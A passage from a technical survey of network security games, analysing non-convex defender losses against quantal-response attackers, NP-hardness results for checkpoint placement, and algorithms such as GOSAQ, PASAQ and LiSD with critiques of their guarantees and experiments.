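Splitting the coverage evenly is bad because some of it is wasted. With 0.4 on each stretch and independent checkpoints, the police man both stretches on 16 per cent of days, and the second checkpoint then adds nothing against smugglers from $s$ because the first has already caught them. At least one checkpoint is up on only 64 per cent of days, compared with 80 per cent if all the coverage is on one stretch.

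A police force could avoid this waste by never patrolling both stretches on the same day. It would then stop 80 per cent of the smugglers from $s$ however it divided the coverage, and the loss would be $0.18 + 0.1(1-x)$, a straight line that is lowest at $x = 0.8$. So the false minimum comes from the independence assumption in the product formula. Scheduling whole placements removes it, but the defender must then deal with an enormous number of placements again.

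The same thing happens on any network if the attacker is unreactive and never crosses a road twice. Trading coverage between two roads then changes the loss along a straight line or a concave curve, as in the table, so the loss is lowest at one end of the trade. If the budget is a whole number, the defender can keep trading until every road has coverage 0 or 1 without raising the loss, so some fixed placement is at least as good as any other coverage.

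Local minima of this kind multiply quickly. If ten districts each had a road like the one in the example and a separate budget of 0.8, the total loss would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, local minima, and only one of them would be the best defence.

### An attacker who reacts

Now suppose two parallel roads lead from $s$ to $t$, so that nobody can meet two checkpoints. The roads are equally attractive, the coverage weight $\omega$ is 4, and the budget is 1. The defender puts $\tfrac12 + d$ on one road and $\tfrac12 - d$ on the other, where $d$ is the shift from an even split. Under SUQR, the attacker takes the road with more coverage with probability

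$$q_1 = \frac{e^{-4(1/2+d)}}{e^{-4(1/2+d)} + e^{-4(1/2-d)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{8d}} = \frac{1-\tanh 4d}{2},$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The attacker takes the other road with probability $q_2 = (1+\tanh 4d)/2$. The chance of capture is

$$q_1\left(\tfrac12+d\right) + q_2\left(\tfrac12-d\right) = \tfrac12 - d\tanh 4d.$$

If the defender loses 1 when the attacker gets through, the expected loss is $\tfrac12 + d\tanh 4d$. Its second derivative, which measures curvature, is

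$$\frac{8\,(1 - 4d\tanh 4d)}{\cosh^2 4d}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is zero when $4d\tanh 4d = 1$, at $4d \approx 1.20$ or $d \approx 0.30$. The loss curves upwards for smaller shifts and downwards for larger ones.

| Shift $d$ | Expected loss | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 0.1 | 0.538 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.095 |
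| 0.3 | 0.750 | 0.117 |
| 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.113 |

The increases in loss grow at first, because each extra shift drives more attackers onto the weaker road. Beyond 0.3 the increases shrink, because most attackers are already there and few are left to move. The average of the losses at 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.866, below the loss of 0.869 at 0.4, so the function isn't convex.

Although the loss is non-convex, it has only one minimum, at the even split. The loss rises steadily with distance from the even split in both directions, so a defender who improves step by step reaches the minimum from any starting point.

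With a general coverage weight $\omega$, the curvature changes sign at a shift of about $1.2/\omega$, which is 0.12 for the weight of 9.85 from the airport experiment. If $\omega$ is below 2.4, that shift would exceed one half, which the budget doesn't allow, so the loss is convex throughout. As $\omega$ goes to infinity, the loss becomes $\tfrac12 + |d|$, which is also convex.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's loss is convex when the attacker's rationality parameter is infinite. Such an attacker takes whichever route hurts the defender most, so the loss is the largest of many route losses. Each route loss is linear in the probabilities of the placements, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. This is why Jain and colleagues can solve their small games by linear programming. In the same games, a logit attacker spreads out over the routes in proportions that depend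 on the coverage, which makes the loss smoother but destroys its convexity.

The non-convexity is easier to handle when each route has at most one checkpoint. Mai and colleagues study networks where every route passes exactly one of the nodes that the defender can protect, and both players' payoffs at that node change linearly with its coverage. They replace the coverage variables with the attacker's weights, which are exponential in coverage. In these variables, each subproblem that their method solves is convex, so any local minimum is also global, even if the nodes differ in value and attractiveness.

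Outside security games, a reacting opponent alone can create several minima. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, give a zero-sum example in which the leader has two actions and the follower four. The leader's losses are as follows:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
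|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays X | 4 | 5 | −8 | 4 |
| Leader plays Y | 5 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

Against a logit follower with $\lambda = 0.92$, the leader's expected loss has three local minima. The loss is about 4.476 when the leader plays X with probability 0.12 or 0.88, and 4.484 at an even mix, so a leader who stopped at the even mix would lose only 0.2 per cent more than the minimum. In this game, each of the leader's actions changes the value of all four of the follower's options, whereas a checkpoint on one of several parallel roads changes the value of that road only.

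Rahman and colleagues found something similar in their decoy game, which has a non-convex loss but no routes. They ran their solver from 50 random starting points each time, and 49 or 50 of the runs converged. The few exceptions ended at local minima a few hundredths of a point worse than the best. This is reassuring for games in which the attacker picks one target, but it is little evidence about networks where a trip can pass several checkpoints.

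### Both at once

The network with two routes, $s$–$a$–$t$ and $s$–$b$–$t$, combines the two features. With the same budget of 0.5, the best defence against the short-sighted attacker puts 0.12 on the road from $s$ to $a$ and 0.38 on the road from $b$ to $t$, for a loss of 7.19. Because the network is symmetric, swapping $a$ and $b$ gives an equally good defence. The average of the two defences puts 0.06 on each of the first roads and 0.19 on each of the last, and has a higher loss of 10 × 0.94 × 0.81, or 7.61.

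The even split over the two first roads, with a loss of 7.50, is a third local minimum. Moving 0.01 of coverage from $s$–$a$ to any of the other three roads raises the loss. A defender who started from an even split over the exits, a natural starting point, and made only small improvements would stay there and lose about 4 per cent more than necessary.

An attacker who compares whole routes reacts only to each route's total coverage. The defender then does best by putting 0.25 on each route, all on either its first or its last road. That gives four equally good defences, each with a loss of 7.50, compared with 7.66 for putting 0.125 on each of the four roads. The extra minima do no harm in this case, because a step-by-step search reaches the same loss whichever one it finds.

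### Diminishing returns, with and without reaction

Some problems without convexity have another property that makes them manageable. A function of a set of checkpoints is submodular if an extra checkpoint never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Gutfraind and colleagues prove that the chance of capturing an unreactive attacker has this property. Let $Q(p)$ be the probability that the attacker takes route $p$, and let $d_e$ be the probability that a checkpoint on road $e$ stops an attacker who passes it. Adding a checkpoint on a new road $e$ of that route raises the chance of capture on it by

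$$Q(p)\,d_e \prod_{e' \in p \cap S}(1-d_{e'}),$$

where $S$ is the set of roads that already have checkpoints. Each further road in $S$ can only shrink the product. Adding up over all routes preserves this, so the total chance of capture has diminishing returns too. The proof uses no other fact about the attacker's movements, so it also works for attackers with memory.

The greedy method places checkpoints one at a time, each where it most increases the chance of capture. Because that chance is submodular in the set of checkpoints, the method captures at least 63 per cent as many attackers as the best placement would. If the defender has $B$ checkpoints, then at any stage adding all $B$ from the best placement would close the gap to the best possible chance of capture. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least $1/B$ of the gap, and the greedy choice does at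 least as well. After $B$ steps at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of the original gap remains, which is below $1/e$. *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage* (2011) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

Gutfraind and colleagues point out that their proof fails if the evader reacts, because the chance of capture along a route may then depend on checkpoints elsewhere. On the two parallel roads, for example, with a coverage weight of 4, a checkpoint that is always on one road stops only 1.8 per cent of attackers, because the other 98.2 per cent take the open road. Adding a second checkpoint on the other road stops the rest, about 55 times as many as the first, so returns increase instead of diminishing.

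The greedy method can then do arbitrarily worse than the best placement. Suppose 90 per cent of smugglers start in a town with two equally attractive roads to the target, and 5 per cent start in each of two villages with one road each. The defender has two checkpoints. A single checkpoint on a town road would stop 1.6 per cent of all smugglers, because nearly all of those in the town would take the other road. One on a village road would stop 5 per cent, so the greedy defender guards one village and then, by the same comparison, the other. This stops 10 per cent of smugglers, whereas checkpoints on both town roads would have stopped 90 per cent.

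A checkpoint can even raise the loss. Suppose one of two open roads leads to a target worth 2 to the defender and the other to a target worth 10. If attackers are equally likely to take either road, the loss is 6. A checkpoint that closes the road to the less valuable target sends nearly all attackers to the other one, and the loss rises to 9.82. The greedy guarantee therefore fails for a second reason, since it also requires that adding a checkpoint never increases the loss.

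Wang and colleagues state that the defender's loss is neither convex nor submodular when the attacker is reactive. They don't give an example, but we can see why from the small networks, where checkpoints in a row on one route have diminishing returns and checkpoints on alternative roads have increasing returns. A city map has both arrangements throughout, so neither pattern holds for the whole map. Wang and colleagues optimize the defence with a general-purpose solver, which may stop at a local minimum.

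### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Local minima defeat one method of search, but another method might work. Complexity theory deals with whether any efficient method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and packing, for which nobody has found one.

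Finding the best defence is hard, but checking a proposed one is quick. Although the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the map, the linear equations for the absorbing chain add up all the routes at once.

Gutfraind and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even if the attackers never react. They reduce from the set cover problem, which asks whether $B$ of the given sets together contain every element. Each set becomes a junction, and each element becomes an attacker who travels through all the junctions whose sets contain that element. In their example, attackers 1 and 3 pass junction R, and attackers 2, 4, 5 and 6 pass junction G, so checkpoints at R and G stop all six. In general, $B$ checkpoints can stop every attacker exactly when $B$ sets cover all the elements. Part of the difficulty is that stopping the same attacker twice gains nothing, which also caused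 the false minimum on the single road.

Their proof uses many attackers with different routes. According to *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage*, two are enough to make the problem hard. Gutfraind and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that it is also hard with a single unreactive attacker. If checkpoints cost different amounts on different roads, the problem is hard even when no two roads lie on the same route, because choosing roads is then the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight.

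These are worst-case results, and typical cases can be much easier. On networks of 100 nodes with four attackers and ten checkpoints, an exact commercial solver took from under a second to 9.75 hours. On the slowest network, a greedy algorithm took less than ten seconds to find a placement whose chance of capture was 75 per cent of the best possible. On most of the other networks, its placement was as good as the exact solver's.

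### The perfectly rational attacker

Jain and colleagues prove two hardness results for the Mumbai game, one for each player's best response. The defender's best response is the best placement of $k$ checkpoints against an attacker who chooses among known routes with known probabilities. As before, the attacker does not react to the defender's choice, and the proof uses set cover.

The same construction extends to the whole game. Suppose a perfectly rational attacker can use only its routes, one for each element. The defender can bring the loss to zero only if every placement in the schedule blocks every route, and such a placement exists exactly when $k$ sets cover all the elements. Wang and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues for this form of the result, in which the defender's problem is NP-hard even if the number of routes is small.

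The attacker's problem is also NP-hard in the Mumbai game, although with independent checkpoints it is only a shortest-path calculation, because the defender schedules whole placements and checkpoints on different roads can therefore be correlated. Jain and colleagues turn a logical formula into a road network in which each road carries a label such as "$x_1$ is true" or "$x_1$ is false". With four variables there are eight labels, and each day the defender picks one at random and blocks every road that carries it. A route that never contradicts itself uses four labels and gets through half the time. A route with one contradiction uses five and gets through three times in eight. To find a route that gets through half the time, the attacker has to find values that make the formula true, which is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. The product formula would give each road coverage of 1/8 and every six-road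 route the same 45 per cent chance, so it would not distinguish routes with contradictions from those without.

The game became much harder to solve as the number of checkpoints grew. On a Mumbai map with 252 junctions, the algorithm of Jain and colleagues took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and more than nine hours with four. That map has at least $10^{12}$ routes, and the defender can place four checkpoints in about $10^{10}$ ways.

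*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) notes that the best commitment against a rational follower can be computed in polynomial time in one-shot games. This doesn't help for Mumbai, because the time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, and that table is too large to write out. The same paper notes that the problem is NP-hard in games with several moves if they include chance events or hidden information.

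### Attackers who make mistakes

The same set cover construction shows that the problem is hard for a logit attacker with a fixed list of routes, as in the model of Ford and colleagues. This attacker takes every listed route with positive probability for any $\lambda$, so the loss is zero only if the defender always blocks every listed route. Deciding whether $k$ checkpoints can do that is NP-hard.

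This argument fails if the attacker can take any route on the map. Blocking every route then means cutting the sources off from the targets, and standard algorithms quickly find the smallest set of roads that does so. It is harder to find the lowest possible loss when the defender has too few resources for a complete cut.

With many attacker types, the defender's problem under local SUQR is NP-hard for every value of the coverage weight $\omega$, at least without the term for risk further ahead. Suppose each type has its own attractiveness scores, and the gaps between the scores are far larger than $\omega$. Full coverage lowers a road's score by only $\omega$, so each type takes nearly the same route whatever the defender does, and the problem becomes the one that Gutfraind and colleagues proved hard. This argument doesn't cover the model of Wang and colleagues, which uses a single set of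 scores for all attackers.

For sequential games in general, Milec and colleagues prove that computing the best commitment against a quantal opponent is NP-hard if the players have hidden information. This holds for logit opponents even in zero-sum games, and for any opponent who chooses better actions more often in games that aren't zero-sum. *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2021) also proves that the problem is NP-hard in general, and identifies conditions under which an approximate solution can be computed in polynomial time.

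Milec and colleagues start from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The leader splits the numbers into two groups, the follower picks one, and the leader receives its sum. If the sums are $5+g$ and $5-g$, a logit follower in a zero-sum game leaves the leader with $5 - g\tanh(\lambda g)$ on average. This payoff has the same form as the chance of capture on two parallel roads, and it is highest when the sums are equal.

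The leader could cheat by tossing a fair coin for every number, which makes the expected sums equal for any list. To prevent this, Milec and colleagues attach each assignment to a side game that has two equally good commitments with worse ones in between, much like their game with three local minima. The side game's separate minima force the leader to choose one group or the other for each number, which is what makes the problem hard in this proof.

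They also examine an alternative, the quantal Nash equilibrium, in which the leader plays a best response to the follower's behaviour while treating that behaviour as fixed. In their game with three minima, this equilibrium is the even mix, which isn't the best commitment. Finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, so it is at least as difficult as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

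### What the exact cover proof establishes

The hardness result closest to the network game is in the 2023 version of Mai and colleagues' paper, which reduces the exact 3-cover problem to the defender's problem. Exact 3-cover is the problem of deciding, given $m$ items and $n$ sets of three items each, whether some of the sets together contain every item exactly once. With six items and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last sets form an exact cover.

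Each set becomes a small network with one red node, followed by a choice of three nodes, one for each item in the set. A bypass lets the attacker avoid all of these nodes. The defender has $n - m/3$ guards for red nodes, which is one in the example, and one guard for each item. The attacker's payoff is 50 at an unguarded node and −50 at a fully guarded one. In the example, the defender guards the red node of {3, 4, 5} and uses the item guards on the nodes of the other two sets. Every route through the nodes then passes one guarded node and one unguarded node, for a total payoff of 0. The bypass also has a payoff of 0, so the attacker is indifferent and breaks the tie in the defender's favor by taking the bypass, and the defender loses nothing. Mai and colleagues prove that the defender can avoid a loss only if an exact cover exists.

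The proof has to stop the defender from dividing guards between nodes, and it does so with an unusual payoff. At coverage $p$, a node is worth

$$50 - 100p - Kp\log p$$

to the attacker, where $K$ is a large constant. The last term is zero at coverage 0 and 1 and positive in between. In the example $K$ is about 348, so a half-guarded node is worth about 120 to the attacker, compared with 50 for an unguarded one. Partial protection attracts attackers, which is the reverse of how coverage works in the rest of the literature. In the same paper, the approximation guarantees assume payoffs that fall linearly with coverage, so the theorem doesn't show that the problem with those payoffs is hard.

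The theorem also covers only $\mu = 0$, the case in which the attacker never errs ($\mu$ is the inverse of the rationality parameter). The proof doesn't directly extend to small positive $\mu$, because it relies on an indifferent attacker choosing the bypass. In the example, twelve routes are tied, and nine of them pass through nodes that the defender wants to protect. A logit attacker takes each of the twelve with equal probability, however small $\mu$ is. The defender loses about 100 on each of the nine, so the expected loss is about 75 instead of 0, even though an exact cover exists.

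The problem may well be NP-hard for positive $\mu$, but this reduction doesn't prove it. The 2023 version's abstract attributes the hardness to the rational setting, and the abstract of the version that Mai and colleagues published in 2024 describes the problem as non-convex without mentioning NP-hardness. Neither this proof nor the set-cover arguments settle the case of a single type of logit attacker who can take any route and is always deterred by coverage.

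## Algorithms for choosing the defence

The defender's problem is simplest when there is no graph and the attacker picks one of several targets. Most of the algorithms for networks build on the methods that solve this case.

### A ratio and a series of yes-or-no questions

Let the attacker's score for target $t$ be $c_t - \omega_t x_t$, which falls in a straight line as coverage rises. Quantal response with expected payoffs and SUQR both have this form. The expected loss is then a ratio:

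$$\text{Loss}(x) = \frac{N(x)}{D(x)}, \qquad N(x) = \sum_t L(t)(1-x_t)\,e^{c_t - \omega_t x_t}, \qquad D(x) = \sum_t e^{c_t - \omega_t x_t}.$$

Ratios are awkward to minimise directly, so the defender uses binary search on the loss. Each step tests whether any defence $x$ brings the loss down to some number $r$. Because $D$ is always positive, $N(x)/D(x) \le r$ exactly when $N(x) - rD(x) \le 0$. The defender therefore minimises $N(x) - rD(x)$, which is not a ratio, and such a defence exists if the minimum is zero or less. Each test halves the range of possible losses.

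In the earlier example of the smuggler with two roads, let $\lambda = 1$. The smuggler gains 6 at A and 4 at B, the defender loses 10 at A and 2 at B, and the defender has one checkpoint to divide between the roads. An even split gives an expected loss of 3.92, so the lowest possible loss is between 0 and 3.92. Binary search then tests 1.96, which the defender can achieve, followed by 0.98 and 1.47, which it cannot, so the lowest loss is between 1.47 and 1.96. Twelve checks in total narrow the range to a thousandth of a point. The best defence puts 0.795 on the road to A and 0.205 on the road to B, for an expected loss of 1.65. If the defender instead puts 0.61 on A, which is nearly ideal against a perfectly rational smuggler, it loses 2.49 against this one.

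Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967, instead starts from any defence, sets $r$ to that defence's loss, minimises $N - rD$, and uses the loss of the resulting defence as the next $r$. The current defence gives $N - rD = 0$, so the minimum cannot be positive. If it is negative, the new defence is better, and if it is zero, the current one is already the best. In the example, the loss falls from 3.92 to 2.02, 1.67 and then 1.65 in three rounds.

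Both methods depend on finding the global minimum of $N - rD$. A "yes" in the binary search is always reliable, because the solver has found a defence that achieves $r$. But if the solver stops at a local minimum, it may miss such a defence and wrongly return "no", and the search then discards the range that contains the best defence.

### A change of variables

The function $N - rD$ is not convex in the coverage. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, make it convex by replacing each coverage $x_t$ with $y_t = e^{-\omega_t x_t}$, which is the factor by which coverage shrinks the target's weight. Since $x_t = -\ln(y_t)/\omega_t$, the function becomes

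$$N - rD = \sum_t e^{c_t}\Big[(L(t) - r)\,y_t + \frac{L(t)}{\omega_t}\,y_t \ln y_t\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is linear and $y \ln y$ is convex, so the sum is convex. The budget constraint becomes $\sum_t -\ln(y_t)/\omega_t \le b$, which also defines a convex set. Standard solvers can therefore solve each step of the binary search correctly in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues call the method GOSAQ and prove that its loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, where $\varepsilon$ is the width of the search range when the search stops.

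The same argument shows that every local minimum of this problem is a global minimum, although the loss isn't convex. Suppose a defence has loss $r$ and some other defence does better. The convex function $N - rD$ is zero at the first and negative at the second, so it is negative at every point between them on the line. Some defences arbitrarily close to the first are therefore better, so the first is not a local minimum.

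The substitution fails if the defender can cover only certain combinations of targets. An air marshal, for example, can't take a flight from A to B and then one from C to D. The coverages must then be averages of feasible schedules. This requirement is linear in $x$ but nonlinear in $y$, so the feasible set is no longer convex and GOSAQ's guarantee no longer holds.

### Straight pieces instead of curves

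PASAQ, the second algorithm in the paper by Yang and colleagues, keeps the original coverages and approximates the only nonlinear functions in $N - rD$, which are $e^{-\omega_t x_t}$ and $x_t e^{-\omega_t x_t}$. It divides the range of $x_t$ from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal segments and replaces each curve with a straight line between the endpoints of each segment. With $\omega_t = 4$ and ten segments, the approximation is never more than about 0.016 from $e^{-4x_t}$.

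The straight lines have different slopes, and without further constraints a solver would fill the most favourable segments first, even if they were in the middle of the range. PASAQ therefore adds yes-or-no variables that allow coverage in a segment only when all earlier segments are full. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These problems are hard in the worst case, but commercial solvers handle many large ones well. Constraints on feasible schedules stay linear, so the defender can add them directly.

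Yang and colleagues prove that the error in PASAQ's loss is at most a constant times $1/K$ plus another constant times $\varepsilon$. The defender can make the error arbitrarily small by increasing $K$ and reducing $\varepsilon$, but the constants grow exponentially with $\omega_t$. In their experiments, rewards go up to 10, penalties go down to −10, and $\lambda$ is 0.76, so $\omega_t$ can reach 15.2. With payoffs at the ends of those ranges, the bound guarantees an error below one point only if PASAQ uses more than two trillion segments. In the experiments, ten segments gave almost the same loss as GOSAQ.

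The experiments used 50 random games for each setting, with up to 1,000 targets. GOSAQ and PASAQ took similar amounts of time without scheduling rules. With these rules, GOSAQ's running time grew exponentially with the size of the game, while PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 feasible schedules in under four minutes. PASAQ became the core of PROTECT, a patrol-planning system that the US Coast Guard deployed in the port of Boston.

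### What changes on a network

With a path-level logit attacker, the defender's objective is also a single ratio, but it sums over routes instead of targets. Binary search and Dinkelbach's method therefore still work, but the change of variables does not, because a route's weight contains the product of the $y$ values of all the guarded places on it, and a product such as $y_1 y_2$ isn't convex. The product is 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but 0.25 halfway between them.

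Local SUQR is worse in this respect because the attacker makes a separate logit choice at each junction. Every junction therefore has its own denominator, the loss combines many ratios, and a single comparison with $r$ cannot clear all the denominators.

Mai and colleagues work with the path-level attacker and with critical nodes that the attacker passes through without being stopped. Let $\ell_s = a_s - c_s x_s$ be the loss when an attacker passes node $s$, and let the attacker's payoff there be $v_s = t_s - w_s x_s$, with noise $\mu = 1/\lambda$. Let $W_s$ be the total weight of all routes through $s$ and $Z$ the weight of all routes. Each question in the binary search asks whether the defender can make

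$$g(x, r) = \sum_s \ell_s W_s - rZ$$

zero or negative. All of these quantities come from the system of linear equations for route weights.

The same system gives the gradient. Extra coverage at node $j$ shrinks the weight of every route through $j$ by the same proportion, so the only new quantities needed are the weights of routes that pass both $j$ and another critical node, which the recursions also provide. After simplification,

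$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} = -W_j\Big[c_j + \frac{w_j}{\mu}\big(\bar\ell_j - r\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar\ell_j$ is the average total loss on routes through $j$. The term $c_j$ is the direct benefit of protecting the node. The other term measures deterrence, which helps if the routes through $j$ are worse than the target loss $r$ and hurts if they are better.

The first algorithm of Mai and colleagues follows this gradient downhill at each step of the binary search. It guarantees only a local minimum, so its "no" answers may be wrong and the final defence has no guarantee.

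### Routes that cross only one critical node

To get a guarantee, Mai and colleagues solve a restricted problem in which the attacker can use only routes that cross exactly one critical node. Each route then contains only one coverage variable. If $H_s$ is the combined weight of the rest of each route through $s$, summed over those routes, the subproblem is to minimise

$$\sum_s H_s\, y_s\,(\ell_s - r), \qquad y_s = e^{v_s/\mu}.$$

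$H_s$ doesn't depend on the coverage. Since $\ell_s$ is linear in $x_s$, and $x_s$ is linear in $\ln y_s$, each term is a linear function of $y_s$ plus a positive multiple of $y_s \ln y_s$. The function $y_s \ln y_s$ is the convex function from GOSAQ, so any local minimum of the subproblem is global. To compute each $H_s$, the method deletes every critical node except $s$ from the graph and runs the recursion on what remains, so it needs one smaller graph per critical node.

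The method builds the smaller graphs, solves the restricted problem by binary search, and then runs the gradient method on the original network to improve the result.

With many critical nodes, all these graphs require a lot of computation. A third algorithm instead raises the cost of travelling between critical nodes in a copy of the network until routes through two critical nodes have almost no weight. Ordinary gradient search on the copy then ends close to the solution of the restricted problem, wherever it starts. The extra error shrinks with the remaining weight of those routes. This only reduces the computation needed to solve the restricted problem, and the quality of its solution for the real network still depends on the real travel costs.

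Some defenders could avoid the approximation by deciding in advance to guard only one place on each route, such as the last road into each target. The restricted problem is then exactly the problem they have to solve. Since an attacker meets at most one checkpoint, it also no longer matters whether a checkpoint ends the trip. On the four-road network with routes through $a$ and $b$, this choice does not weaken the defence against a path-level attacker, because the best defence already puts each route's coverage on a single road.

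### How far the guarantee reaches

When routes can cross several critical nodes, the quality of the restricted solution depends on two ratios. For each critical node, Mai and colleagues divide the weight of routes that cross it and at least one other by the weight of routes that cross it alone. The largest value over all nodes and all coverages is $\beta_1$. The number $\beta_2$ is the largest value of the same ratio for the network as a whole. If $x^*$ solves the restricted problem and $\kappa$ is the sum over all critical nodes of the largest possible loss at each, their theorem, restated for losses, is

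$$\text{Loss}(x^*) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{Loss}_{\min} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big)\kappa, \qquad \eta = (1+\beta_1)(1+\beta_2).$$

The limit on the loss is a weighted average of the smallest possible loss and $\kappa$. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.1$, $\eta$ is 1.21, and the loss is at most 0.826 times the smallest possible loss plus $0.174\kappa$. In the paper's terms, the defender's reward is at least 0.826 times the optimal reward, minus $0.174\kappa$.

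Suppose there are five critical nodes, each with a loss of 10 when unprotected, and the best defence loses 4. Then $\kappa$ is 50 and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 12. But with $\beta_1 = 0.1$ the attacker passes at most 1.1 critical nodes on average, so even a defender who protects nothing loses at most 11. The guarantee is therefore uninformative here, and it weakens as critical nodes are added because $\kappa$ grows. With 80 such nodes, guaranteeing a loss within one point of the minimum would require both ratios to be below about 0.0006.

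The theorem is weaker than it needs to be. The proof uses $\kappa$ only to make sure that adding it to the defender's reward on any route gives a positive number, and the largest total loss on a single route is enough for that. If no route in the example crosses more than two critical nodes, $\kappa$ can be 20 instead of 50, and the guaranteed loss falls to 6.8, which is informative but still 70 per cent above the minimum.

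A second, more serious problem is that the proof counts only routes that cross at least one critical node, so the theorem can fail if the attacker can avoid them all. Suppose the two-road smuggling example had a third road, where the defender loses nothing and which the smuggler scores at 6. No route crosses two guarded places, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are zero and the theorem implies that the restricted problem gives the best possible defence. But the restricted problem ignores the third road and still puts 0.795 on the road to A, for a loss of 0.105. The best defence puts about 0.725 there and loses 0.095, so the restricted problem's loss is 10 per cent higher. This is easy to fix by adding the weight of the routes that avoid every critical node to the denominator of the restricted problem. That weight is constant, so the subproblem stays convex, and the proof then holds.

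### Results on random networks

Mai and colleagues tested the methods on random networks without cycles, with 20 to 100 nodes, 80 per cent of them critical. An edge joined each possible pair of nodes with probability 0.8, and $\mu$ was 2. They generated 20 datasets for each network size. They compared their gradient search with a baseline that estimates the sums from 1,000 sampled routes. The table gives each method's average value as a percentage of the value from the restricted-problem method.

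| Nodes | Sampling 1,000 routes | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| 40 | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| 80 | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 96.8% | 99.99% |

Nobody computed the true optimum for these networks, so the 99.99 per cent figure shows only that the two methods nearly agree, and both could give defences much worse than the best one. Their agreement is less surprising because the restricted-problem method ends with the same gradient search on the same network and differs mainly in its starting point.

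The theorem can't explain the good results either. Most routes on such dense networks cross many critical nodes. A rough calculation from the settings puts $\beta_2$ in the hundreds for 20 nodes and above a trillion for 100, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. The restricted problem seems to be a good way to choose a starting point here.

The payoffs also differ from those in most security problems. The defender's payoff at each node is a random gain between 0 and 2, so the simulated defender benefits when attackers pass more critical nodes, whereas a police force would want them to pass fewer. The methods might rank the same if the payoffs were losses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

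### Sampled routes and integer programming

In the version published in 2024, Mai and colleagues add LiSD, a method that combines sampling with PASAQ's straight pieces. It fixes a reference coverage and draws $N$ routes from the attacker's route probabilities under that coverage. For any other coverage, it multiplies each sampled route's contribution by the ratio of the route's new weight to its reference weight, so that averages over the $N$ routes estimate the sums over all routes. LiSD then replaces the exponential on each sampled route with $K$ straight pieces and solves the resulting problem with a mixed-integer solver.

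The guarantee is probabilistic. For each question of the binary search, the result is within $\alpha$ of the best with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if

$$N \ge \frac{9M^2}{2\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4}{\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \ge \frac{6NB}{\alpha},$$

where $M$ and $B$ depend on the range of the payoffs. Even if both equal 1, an error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence needs about 2,000 routes and 118,000 pieces for each, or more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. Mai and colleagues used 90 routes and 20 pieces, which makes 1,800. They justify these numbers by experiment: raising $K$ to 100 changed the results by 0.3 per cent, and raising $N$ to 150 changed them by about 3 per cent.

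The formula for $N$ may also underestimate the number of samples needed. It comes from an inequality about the average of a random sample, which applies to a defence chosen before the sample is drawn. The solver chooses the defence after seeing the sample, so it can pick one that does well on that sample only by chance. Guarding against this usually takes more samples as the number of coverage variables grows, but the formula does not include that number.

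The 2024 experiments use the same kind of random network, with 20 instances of each size. This table shows how often each method found the best defence of all those compared.

| Nodes | LiSD | Gradient search with exact sums | Sampling with gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 40 | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 80 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 45% | 15% | 15% |

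LiSD gave the best result most often at every network size. It was also the fastest on 100 nodes, taking 1.8 minutes against 15 for the gradient search with exact sums, although LiSD ran on several processor cores and the gradient search on one. On large networks its results were only slightly better. At 100 nodes, its average improvement over the worst method on each instance was 93 per cent, against 89 per cent for the gradient search. The text refers to four methods but the tables show three, which probably explains why two rows add up to less than 100 per cent.

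These results further weaken the 2023 benchmark. On 100 nodes, the gradient search had seemed to come within 0.01 per cent of the best known value, but it was alone in finding the best solution on only 15 per cent of the new instances of that size. LiSD's solutions aren't certified optima either, since another method beats it on about half of the instances.

### General-purpose solvers and random starts

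A defender can also ignore the problem's special structure and minimise the loss with a general-purpose solver. A common choice is sequential least squares programming, which approximates the loss near the current defence by a bowl-shaped quadratic function and the constraints by linear functions. It moves towards the minimum of this simpler problem and repeats, but may stop at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues use this kind of solver for local SUQR, where the guaranteed methods don't apply.

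The usual safeguard is to run the solver from many random starting points and keep the best result. The evidence for this is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared their algorithms with BRQR, an earlier method that uses many starts, and found that BRQR gave the worst defences and took the longest. The gap widened quickly as the number of targets grew, and raising the number of starts from 20 to 100 barely helped. Without scheduling rules, every local minimum in these games is also global, so the solver must have stopped before it reached a minimum. This may be because the loss is nearly flat when each of several hundred targets draws a tiny share of the attacks, a problem that more starts do little to fix.

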